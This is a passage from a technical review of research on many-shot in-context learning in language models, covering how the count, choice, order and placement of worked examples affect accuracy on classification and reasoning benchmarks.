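Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrations in In-Context Learning for LLMs with Large Label Space*, studied classification tasks with many labels. They conclude that a strong model, such as GPT-4, might need no examples if the class names are descriptive. Human-written examples could still help on datasets with extremely large label spaces, though automatically generated ones might not. This fits reasonably well with Baek and colleagues' result on Banking-77, where filtered synthetic examples added only about a point.

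A list of class names probably can't replace every example, though. Chung and colleagues put all 77 intents in the instruction of their Banking-77 prompts and still report steady improvement on classification tasks with up to 128 examples, using Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. This partly answers the worry that Bertsch and colleagues' gains came only from showing the model the list of labels.

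Chung and colleagues plot normalised accuracy, which is the distance from a curve's own average divided by its standard deviation. A rise of half a point can look as steep on this plot as a rise of ten, so the plot doesn't show how much the examples added. A bank with plain label names should therefore first try a prompt with the full list of labels and no examples, then see how much examples improve it.

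### Worked solutions for ordinary and reasoning models

For tasks that need several steps of reasoning, the kind of model also seems to matter. *Reasoning models* are trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer. Chung and colleagues compared them with ordinary models on maths problems and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. The prompts contained up to 128 chain-of-thought demonstrations, which used the worked solutions supplied with each dataset.

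The ordinary models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) were unstable, and their accuracy often fell as examples were added. Other studies also found little benefit for ordinary models. According to *RiOT* (2025), going from 4 to 20 worked examples raised the score by 0.4 points on one reasoning dataset and lowered it by 0.3 on another, although a few examples did better than none. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 models reasoned no better in maths with worked examples than when asked to think step by step.

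Chung and colleagues' ordinary models are better described as unstable than as worse when given more examples. When the researchers repeated the geometry test with new examples in five random orders, Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 23.6% with 16 examples to 32.8% with 90, but the standard deviation across orders was about 6 points at 90. Qwen2.5 14B barely changed, slipping from 58.4% to 57.4%.

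The reasoning models did better. Chung and colleagues report that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on maths, and that Qwen3 improved almost steadily. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the examples in their original order.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
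| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

These scores only partly support the claim that reasoning models improve with more examples. Qwen3-14B's gain on geometry came entirely between 64 and 128 examples, so a study that stopped at 64 would have reported a slight decline. Its accuracy on DetectiveQA fell. GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed flat on geometry and rose on DetectiveQA, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 154 questions, in which case the rise would be only eight more correct answers.

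The best evidence for the claim is a repeat of the number theory test with new examples in five random orders. Qwen3-14B's average rose at every step, from 86.3% with 16 examples to 91.2% with 128, and the standard deviation stayed below one point. Qwen3-8B peaked at 88.0% with 64 examples, then dropped to 86.9%.

Chung and colleagues think a model has to reason at length to benefit from many worked solutions. To test this, they put 128 examples in the prompt and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. Geometry accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.8% for the larger model and from 67.0% to 62.6% for the smaller one. But turning off reasoning would probably lower geometry accuracy with any number of examples. To show that reasoning is what makes a long set useful, they would also need to make the same comparison with 16 examples.

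They also found that Qwen3-14B wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens with 128 geometry examples than with 16, and got more answers right. It may not have had to work out methods that the examples already showed. The shorter reasoning would offset a little of the cost of the longer prompt.

### What models take from worked solutions

Models seem to use worked solutions differently from labelled bank messages. Chung and colleagues gave five models either the training questions closest in meaning to the test question or the ones furthest from it. The similar examples worked best on Banking-77, which uses labelled bank messages. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they did worse than both the dissimilar examples and the original set.

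One of their geometry problems shows why. It asks for the length of one part of a right-angled triangle's longest side, which is divided by a perpendicular line from the opposite corner. The retrieved example also involves right-angled triangles and asks for a length, but its solution uses a rule that applies only to triangles with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The two questions look alike but need different methods, whereas bank messages that look alike usually have the same label.

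In another experiment, Chung and colleagues tested whether models use the reasoning in the examples. They kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first problem, so nearly all the reasoning was irrelevant.

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced | 57.6 | 65.8 |
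| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Replaced | 67.0 | 70.6 |

Replacing the solutions with irrelevant ones did no harm with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered the two models' scores by 1.3 and 2.5 points. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples. The drops support that, but they are small, and most of the benefit of the longer set didn't depend on its reasoning. Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points from the longer set with correct solutions and 8.1 with irrelevant ones, while Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.5. Something else in the longer prompts must have helped, perhaps the range of questions or the form of the answers.

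The source of the solutions mattered more. Chung and colleagues had models solve the training problems and used those solutions as examples. With 128 number theory examples, Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's. With 16 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with its own solutions and 23.6% with the dataset's, even though the researchers had picked solutions in which Llama got the answer wrong.

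They explain this by "ease of understanding": a model can follow reasoning more easily when it resembles its own. The dataset's solutions may also have done harm by leading a weak model to imitate a terse style that it can't use well. Llama's accuracy with its own wrong solutions hardly changed between 16 and 90 examples, as we would expect if those examples were mostly harmless rather than helpful.

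A model sometimes scored higher with a stronger model's solutions as examples than with its own, but only in short prompts. On number theory, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% with 16 solutions by Qwen3-14B and 83.6% with 16 of its own. With 128 solutions, it scored 81.2% using Qwen3-14B's and 88.5% using its own. Chung and colleagues suggest that more capable models gain less from their own solutions, but in the repeated number theory test, Qwen3-14B gained more than Qwen3-8B at every set size.

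### A smoother order

Bertsch and colleagues found that the order of examples matters less as sets get longer, but Chung and colleagues report that it matters more when the examples are worked solutions. They put the same examples in five random orders and found that accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew. When they repeated this with new examples, the variation grew for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5 14B but not for Qwen3-14B, so sensitivity to order tends to grow with the number of worked solutions but doesn't always.

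They suspected that abrupt changes of topic were the problem. To measure them, they represented the examples as points in space, as Baek and colleagues did, so that a sequence of examples traces a path. The turn at example i is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it:

θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) ]

Here eᵢ is the point for example i. The angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead and 180 if it doubles back. The total curvature is the sum of these angles. Among random orders of 128 maths examples, those with more curvature tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. The researchers sampled only five orders for each test, so that figure is fairly uncertain.

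Finding the smoothest order by trying them all is impossible, since even 16 examples have about 21 trillion orders. Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a good one instead:

1. It gives each pair of examples a cost, which is the distance between them plus an estimate of how sharply the path would turn.
2. It builds a cheap route through all the examples by repeatedly moving to the nearest one, then improves the route by reversing sections of it.
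3. It cuts the route at its longest step to get a first and a last example.
4. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result.

This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for 128 examples. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original order, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | −0.63 | +2.51 | +3.75 | +0.83 |
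| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | +5.22 | +3.34 | +5.42 | +0.21 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | −1.11 | −0.11 | +1.48 | −0.19 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | −0.37 | +1.48 | +3.48 | +0.37 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 | +2.59 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 |

The average gain in the table is about 1.6 points, but Chung and colleagues quote the largest, 5.42, in their summary. In geometry, the better order also changes the best number of examples for GPT-5.2, which scored 81.2% with 16 well-ordered examples and 76.0% with 128.

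The original order could have been unusually bad, so the researchers also compared smooth orders with deliberately jerky ones that still kept related examples near each other. The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, which is good evidence that smoothness itself helps. But for GPT-5.2 on geometry, the smooth order's lead shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that order matters more in longer sets.

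### DeepSeek's advice to use no examples

The company that made one of these reasoning models recommends using no examples. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and they advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. They give no figures with this advice, and *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), which compares published claims about prompting, lists the prompts behind it as "not stated".

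Later tests mostly agree with DeepSeek. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about odd variations on the real world, a later version of R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but only 88% to 98% correctly with a few, depending on the puzzle's rules. Most of the ordinary models also did worse with examples, so the cause in that test may not be specific to reasoning models. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs became less accurate on GPQA with each increase in the number of examples. The decline was worst when the examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning.

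Reasoning models can lose accuracy even when the examples are good. To test whether poor examples were to blame, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models one to three of R1's own long solutions to the problems most similar to each test question. Two of the models had learned from R1's outputs. Every model got worse, and each extra example lowered accuracy further. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three by as much as 35. On GPQA, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 points.

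The examples sometimes failed to help, for two reasons. Models sometimes treated a similar problem as the same problem and copied its steps. In one case, an example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, and a model wrongly used the same split on a question about divisibility. At other times, models missed the useful strategy in the example, such as listing every forbidden seating arrangement.

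Their remedy keeps the examples but stops the model from copying them. The model first compares the example with the new problem and writes down which techniques carry over, then solves the problem using those notes without seeing the example. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME from 34% to 48%. Like the results with Honda and colleagues' cheat sheet, this suggests that a summary of worked solutions can be more useful than the solutions themselves.

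*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict DeepSeek outright. It found that five worked examples greatly improved most of the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter version went from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. But 10% is oddly low for a model of this kind, given that R1 itself scored 79.8% on the same competition. Without examples, the models often either hardly reasoned or second-guessed themselves hundreds of times per question. The examples probably made up for a prompt or setting that wasn't working. The 8-billion-parameter model, which had the best AIME score without examples, dropped from 36.7% to 23.3% with them.

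DeepSeek's advice and Chung and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile, because DeepSeek compared some examples with none, while Chung and colleagues compared 128 examples with 16 and never tested a prompt without any. Both could be right if accuracy falls with the first few examples and then recovers as more are added. Wang, Liang and colleagues also chose the most similar problems as their examples, which Chung and colleagues found harmful for reasoning.

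In Chung and colleagues' maths tests, a prompt with no examples may have scored higher than any of the example sets would. They took their geometry problems from MATH, the collection behind the MATH500 test. DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 97.3% on MATH500, while GPT-5.2, a newer model, never got above 81.2% on the geometry problems. Geometry is only one of the subjects in MATH, but it is unlikely to be hard enough to explain that gap. Either the examples lowered accuracy, or the scoring, which required an exact match, rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. If the scoring was the cause, some of the improvement with more examples may just come from the model learning the expected answer format, which would also explain why irrelevant solutions worked nearly as well for Qwen3-8B.

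For maths and science problems, the sensible way to start with a reasoning model is to give it a clear instruction and no examples. This may not work for the bank's labels, because nearly all the evidence against giving examples to reasoning models comes from problems whose answers don't depend on anyone's own conventions.

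## Why long sets of examples can lower performance

Models sometimes do worse when given more examples, although an ideal learner would do at least as well on average because it could ignore any that didn't help. The main suspected causes are the length of the prompt, attention spread too thinly, distraction by near-matches, copying from the examples, and the position of the examples in the prompt. These causes are hard to tell apart because adding an example usually changes several of them at once.

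### How far models fall short of an ideal learner

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, split the avoidable error after t examples into two parts:

avoidable error(t) = Bayes risk(t) + excess risk(t)

The *Bayes risk* is the error an ideal learner still makes after seeing t examples, because they don't fully reveal the task. It never rises as t grows. The *excess risk* is the additional error the real model makes. More examples therefore make a model worse only if its excess risk grows by more than the Bayes risk shrinks.

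Joo and Klabjan trained small networks with GPT-2's design to predict points on noisy curves, a task for which they could calculate the ideal prediction. Each training prompt had 50 example points. The networks needed at most about 10% more examples than an ideal learner to reach an easy accuracy target, and about 45% more to reach the hardest targets. Their error generally kept falling up to 100 examples, twice the training length, but in much longer prompts the gap between their error and the ideal learner's rose sharply.

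Even a constant excess risk makes extra examples less and less useful. Suppose the Bayes risk is 1/√t after t examples and the model always adds 0.1. To reach a total risk of 0.5, the ideal learner needs 4 examples and the model needs 7. To reach 0.2, the ideal learner needs 25 and the model needs 100. Adding examples never raises the model's risk, although it can't bring the risk all the way down to 0.1.

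Under this theory, performance should plateau as examples are added and decline mainly in prompts much longer than those the model trained on. That fits the collapse in Llama 3.1 70B's performance at 128,000 tokens, which Zou and colleagues attributed to too little training on long texts. But it doesn't fit Tang and colleagues' tests on software requirements, where scores began to fall after 5 to 20 short examples.

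*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) also argues that more examples should identify a task more reliably. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" could be about capitals or largest cities, so the answer for the United States could be Washington or New York. Adding "Australia → Sydney" shows that the task is to name the largest city, because Sydney isn't the capital. The paper proves that the influence of the instruction's wording generally shrinks at least exponentially as examples are added, except when a prompt attaches different wrong instructions to different examples.

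### Three examples, opposite effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found large effects with only three examples. They tested models of about 8 billion parameters on 200 competition problems from MATH500. The examples were correct worked solutions to other problems, chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
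|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7 | 77.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.5 | 68.1 |

The examples may have raised Gemma's score mostly by teaching it the answer format, not by improving its mathematics. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the box that the prompt required, so the scoring program marked correct answers wrong. When the researchers used another model to find the answers, Gemma scored 91.1% without examples. They don't report a rescored result for the three-example prompt, so we can't tell how much the examples helped beyond the format. Format errors also distorted some of Honda and colleagues' results, but in that study longer prompts caused more of these errors.

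Ministral's loss looks more serious. Zhang and colleagues investigated it by replacing the random examples with similar ones that had much longer solutions, taken from problems that had produced both right and wrong attempts. The table shows the results with three of these examples and with one. "Answered an example" is the share of responses that wrongly gave the answer to an example, and the last column is the accuracy of the remaining responses, calculated from the other figures.

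| Examples | Tokens in prompt | Accuracy | Answered an example | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 | 80 |
| 1 similar | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 | 80 |
| 3 similar | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 | 74 |

The researchers cite both length and distraction as causes. Accuracy did follow length here, since the two shorter prompts gave nearly the same score. But in almost nine-tenths of its errors on the longest prompt, Ministral answered the wrong problem. When it answered the right one, it was correct about 74% of the time, compared with 87.5% without examples. Its reasoning may have worsened too, but by much less than the overall drop to 26.5%.

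Short lessons drawn from solution attempts didn't lower performance in this way. Ministral scored 88.3% when these lessons replaced the full solutions, about the same as with nothing added to the prompt. Unlike a worked solution, a lesson doesn't contain another problem for the model to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of example quality. For each of 318 problems, they wrote a variant that could be solved in the same way and used it as the only example. Accuracy was higher than with no examples or with irrelevant ones. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating the good example or adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose further at first but eventually fell below the level without examples, even when they only repeated the good example.

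The researchers conclude that length alone can push accuracy below the no-example baseline, but their experiment doesn't establish this because the padding consisted of solved problems. Each copy added another problem that the model could answer by mistake. That answer would be marked wrong because the researchers had removed variants with the same final answer as the original. Padding with unrelated prose would be a better test of the effect of length.

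### Adding length without adding examples

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length alone, though not on few-shot prompts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, they kept each problem the same and inserted padding between its description and its question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 70.6% to 35.5%. The model could still find the problem in the text. When the researchers had it copy out the relevant part and then solve the problem from the copy alone, it scored 66.7%.

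Commercial models usually lost less, at least when the padding was blank space. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the school maths problems and 1 point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths problems and lost 4 on MMLU. Claude fell by 68 points on MMLU, to 14.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so Claude probably stopped giving usable answers.

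To remove distraction, Du and colleagues masked the padding in two open models, so the models couldn't attend to it but the two parts of the problem stayed just as far apart. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points at 30,000 tokens, depending on the model and task.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that masking measures the effect of length. Liu hid one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time when it could attend to the neutral text, but only 48% to 54% of the time when that text was masked. The drop may occur because masking creates a long gap between positions, which models never encounter in training. Blank space, which is also unusual input, lowered the same model's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, while neutral text lowered it only to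 57.5%.

Liu's objection doesn't apply to the essays, which were ordinary, visible text. Looking up a code is also much easier than solving a problem, so added length could hurt problem solving without hurting lookup.

Tests on more recent reasoning models suggest that it can be. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave models hard problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and as the second problem in a chat that already contained another problem and its answer. The last setting is close to a 1-shot prompt, although the model is not told to learn from the first problem. The table gives accuracy in percent on olympiad mathematics and on GPQA, the test of advanced science.

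| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, after Shakespeare | Maths, after another problem | GPQA, alone | GPQA, after Shakespeare | GPQA, after another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.7 |
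| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 73.2 |

No score rose, and most fell by a few points. The models also usually wrote fewer reasoning tokens, in one case 74% fewer. On easier maths problems, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages halved it.

Most of the missing reasoning was models checking their work. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3 32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Asking models to think harder restored little of the lost reasoning.

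This may be part of the reason that a few examples lower the accuracy of some reasoning models. Rodionov and colleagues found that the loss was concentrated on medium and hard problems. The same effect could also explain why Qwen3-14B reasoned less with the longest set of geometry examples in Chung and colleagues' tests. Its accuracy rose in that case, so less checking isn't always harmful.

Sensitivity to padding also varies by model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded spelling questions to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. The added length didn't hurt every model, but padding in English hurt some badly.

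### Competition for attention

A long set of examples differs from neutral padding because every example has the same format as the one the model needs. The attention weights in a head always add up to one, so the examples compete for a fixed total. The share that goes to a relevant example is

share = eˢ / (eˢ + Σⱼ e^sⱼ)

Here s is the score that the head gives the relevant example, and the sⱼ are the scores of the others. If the relevant example scores 5 above each of the other N − 1, its share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1), where e⁵ is about 148. The last column of the table shows the combined share of the relevant examples when one in ten is relevant, instead of only one in the whole set.

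| Examples in the prompt (N) | Share if one is relevant | Share if one in ten is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 60% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 94% |

The middle column illustrates the usual argument that long sets dilute attention. It assumes a single attention head and equally distracting examples, but real models can avoid this dilution. They have many heads, which can attend to different things. A head can also separate the scores more widely. A lead of 9.7 instead of 5 would keep the share at 94% with 1,000 examples. A larger set also normally contains more examples that are relevant. A random thousand of the bank's messages would include about 13 for each intent, so the last column is closer to the bank's situation.

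Near-matches are a bigger problem than unrelated examples. In the case with 100 examples and one relevant one, raising the scores of ten others to 1 below the relevant example's score lowers the relevant example's share from 60% to 19%. Raising the other 89 to the same level lowers it further to about 3%, so the first ten account for most of the drop.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found a similar pattern in accuracy. They gave models questions with 128,000 tokens of text, in which one passage contained the answer. Keeping the length fixed, they gradually replaced the filler with near-matches, which were passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. The first 10% of the near-matches typically caused far more than a tenth of the total drop in accuracy, and for Qwen2.5 7B on one dataset they caused 58% of it. Unless filtering removed nearly all the near-matches,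 it helped mainly by shortening the prompt, so length apparently mattered here too.

When Liu replaced the neutral text with other statements about secret codes, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time when all the other statements were about different things, but only 25% to 52% of the time when at least one contradicted the correct statement.

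In these short prompts, the share of attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' performance, while length explained at most 8%. Liu measured attention without changing it, so this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

Two almost identical messages labeled with different intents would be the bank's equivalent of a contradictory code, so the bank should fix inconsistent labels before adding more examples. Other near-matches should usually help. Competition between examples could do more harm in reasoning tasks, where Chung and colleagues call similarity between questions a weak guide to the right procedure.

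### Copying from the examples

Ministral's habit of answering the wrong problem is an extreme form of copying. Wang and colleagues, who gave reasoning models long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, tried to find out when copying does its damage. They describe a response as two stages:

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the new problem, D is the set of examples, z is the model's reasoning and y is its final answer. The examples can affect both the reasoning and the answer. To stop examples from directly affecting the answer, the researchers let two models reason with one example in the prompt, then removed it before the models answered. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but lower than with no example. Some of the harm therefore happens when the model writes its answer, and the rest probably comes from reasoning that the example influenced.

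Longer sets can make a model follow its examples more closely, including their mistakes. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that with four or five examples, incorrect reasoning or answers made little difference to accuracy. With 40 examples, incorrect reasoning cut accuracy by about half on school maths problems and on questions about dates. Apparently, a model can no longer rely on what it already knows once it sees dozens of bad examples.

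This can explain a decline only if the examples contain errors or methods that don't suit the new problem. A few errors in a large set may be tolerable, as they were in Baek and colleagues' tests.

### Where the examples are in the prompt

A longer set also puts more examples in the middle of the prompt. Gao and colleagues recount that in 2023 *Lost in the Middle* found that models favoured information at the start and end of a prompt and neglected the middle. If that were still generally true, many of the examples in a long set would be wasted.

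Newer models seem to miss the middle of a prompt less often when the search is easy. Liu placed the secret code at random depths in the neutral text, and Qwen2.5 1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, which would not have been possible if it had regularly missed the middle. Length can still lower performance when the information is well placed. When Du and colleagues put the whole problem at the end of the prompt, after 30,000 tokens of blank space, Llama 3 8B lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17. Some of that loss may be due to the blank space itself.

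Moving the whole set of examples can affect results more than moving one example within it. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) tested ten models on eight tasks with the same block of examples in four places, from the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) to the end of the user's message. In some cases, moving the block changed almost half of a model's predictions. The largest reported change in accuracy is 20 points in one part of the paper and 50 in another. Models generally did better with the examples near the beginning, though larger models benefited less. Caching also requires a fixed set to come before the new message, so the cheaper arrangement is usually the more accurate one.

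## How the choice, order and format of examples change the result

The choice and arrangement of examples in a prompt sometimes change accuracy more than the number of examples does. This also partly explains the conflicting results, since two studies could test 100 examples each and get very different scores because of details that the researchers considered unimportant. On some tasks, however, a larger set helps far more than a better-chosen one.

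### Seventy-seven similar examples or thousands of random ones

Upasani and colleagues varied both the number and the choice of examples on Banking-77, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They went up to 5,390 examples, which filled the model's 128,000-token window. With examples drawn at random from the whole dataset, accuracy was 80.8% with 3,850 examples (an average of 50 per class) and 82.3% with 5,390 (70 per class). The researchers call this a plateau, but accuracy could also have still been rising slowly when the window filled. The 1.5-point difference is too small to tell, since accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between repeated runs with the examples reordered.

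They compared four ways to fill a prompt of a given size:

- random examples from the whole dataset
- the examples closest in meaning to the new message, whatever their labels
- random examples, with the same number from every class
- the closest examples within each class, with the same number from every class

The 77 examples closest to the new message gave the best result in the comparison. The single closest example from each class, also 77 in total, gave 83.4%. Both sets beat 5,390 random examples, which strongly supports the idea that the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

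Adding more similar examples then lowered accuracy, to 67.4% with 70 of the closest examples from each class. Adding random examples from the whole dataset kept raising accuracy, so Upasani and colleagues recommend similar examples for small sets and varied ones for large sets. But Bertsch and colleagues found only a small drop on the same dataset. When they used BM25, the word-matching search method, to choose examples for their 80,000-token Llama-2, accuracy fell from a peak of 94.0% to 93.0% with the longest prompt.

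The results for balanced sets are also puzzling. Random examples with equal numbers from each class did worse than the closest examples at every size, so a balanced set of 5,390 must have scored below 67.4%. A set of the same size drawn without regard to class scored 82.3%, although such a draw also averages 70 examples per class. Upasani and colleagues think that forcing balance fills the prompt with redundant examples, but that seems too weak to explain a gap of 15 points. They don't say how they ordered the balanced sets. If they grouped the examples by class, the order could be the cause, since scores fell by 25.7 points when Bertsch and colleagues grouped examples that way.

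The larger Llama 3.3 70B did better than the 8B model with small and medium sets. The 8B model then caught up, and the 70B model's accuracy dropped at the largest size. The researchers suggest that the examples influenced it too strongly. Prompt length is at least as likely a cause, because Zou and colleagues saw the closely related Llama 3.1 70B's performance collapse at the same length, 128,000 tokens.

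Instruction tuning made a much bigger difference than any of this. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 33.9% with 3,850 examples and 35.9% with 5,390. Some of its wrong answers may have been outside the list of labels, since Bertsch and colleagues got 88.1% from an older model when they restricted its output to valid labels.

### Gains on other tasks

Upasani and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 examples of eight other tasks. DROP scores are F1, the translation scores are BLEU, and the rest are accuracy in percent.

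| Task | What the model does | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Answers questions about a passage | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| FDA | Extracts facts from documents | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE | Extracts facts from web pages | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers school science questions | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | Solves school maths problems | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
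| GPQA | Answers advanced science questions | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| WMT16 | Translates English into German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| WMT16 | Translates German into English | 44.8 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The first four examples gave most of the benefit on nearly every task. On ARC-Challenge they added 55 points, and they must have done this by showing the model how to answer, because four examples can't teach it that much science. Going from 4 to 32 examples added about 3 points on DROP and the two extraction tasks, which have their own conventions about what counts as an answer. It added less than a point on the other tasks, except GPQA, which lost 3 points.

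In a separate GPQA test, the examples included reasoning. Accuracy rose up to four examples, then levelled off and fell, although 32 examples took up only 14,700 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the reasoning in at most ten steps, and the researchers kept the 133 solutions with correct answers. These solutions all came from the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the same set used for the test, and the researchers don't say they kept a question's own solution out of its prompt. If some prompts did include it, this would have happened more often with larger example sets and should have raised accuracy, so this flaw is unlikely to explain the fall.

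### Retrieving the nearest examples

The most common selection method picks new examples for every query. With embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, it works like this:

1. A small model turns every labelled example into an embedding, once.
2. When a new message arrives, the same model turns it into an embedding too.
3. The program scores each example by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 if they point the same way.
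4. The examples with the highest scores go into the prompt.

BM25 matches words instead, so for the disputed direct debit it would probably miss a message like "someone set up a monthly payment without asking me", which embeddings could find.

Both methods need a large labelled collection, and both prevent most caching.

### A few similar examples after a fixed set

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with caching. Each prompt starts with a large fixed set of examples, which a server can cache, followed by the 20 examples most similar to the query. A 200-shot prompt has 180 fixed examples and 20 selected for the query.

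A program can choose the fixed examples at random or by clustering. The clustering method sorts the embeddings of the test questions into up to 20 clusters, finds the centre of each and takes the labelled examples nearest to those centres. It uses the test questions in advance, but not their answers. A bank could cluster last month's messages instead.

The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples on four tasks: inference between sentences, TREC with 50 labels, maths problems and choosing software tools. A mix of similar and random examples matched or beat a prompt of only similar ones. On TREC with 50 examples, the mix scored more than 11% higher on Flash and more than 6% higher on Pro than a fixed set chosen by clustering. On tool choice, similar examples alone were no better than no examples, random ones helped, and the mix helped more.

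Golchin and colleagues estimate that caching examples cuts the computation attention requires by about half with 50 examples and 90% with 200. A customer's bill would fall by less, because these figures cover only attention. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, retrieving 200 bank examples for every query would cost $54,000 per million queries. Caching 180 and retrieving 20 would cost about $10,300.

The mix also helped when examples were scarce. On three reasoning puzzles with only 100 labelled examples each, replacing part of the full set with extra copies of the examples most similar to the question raised scores by about 3% to 6%. Repeating examples can apparently help if they are relevant to the question.

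### Choosing a fixed set by gradient matching

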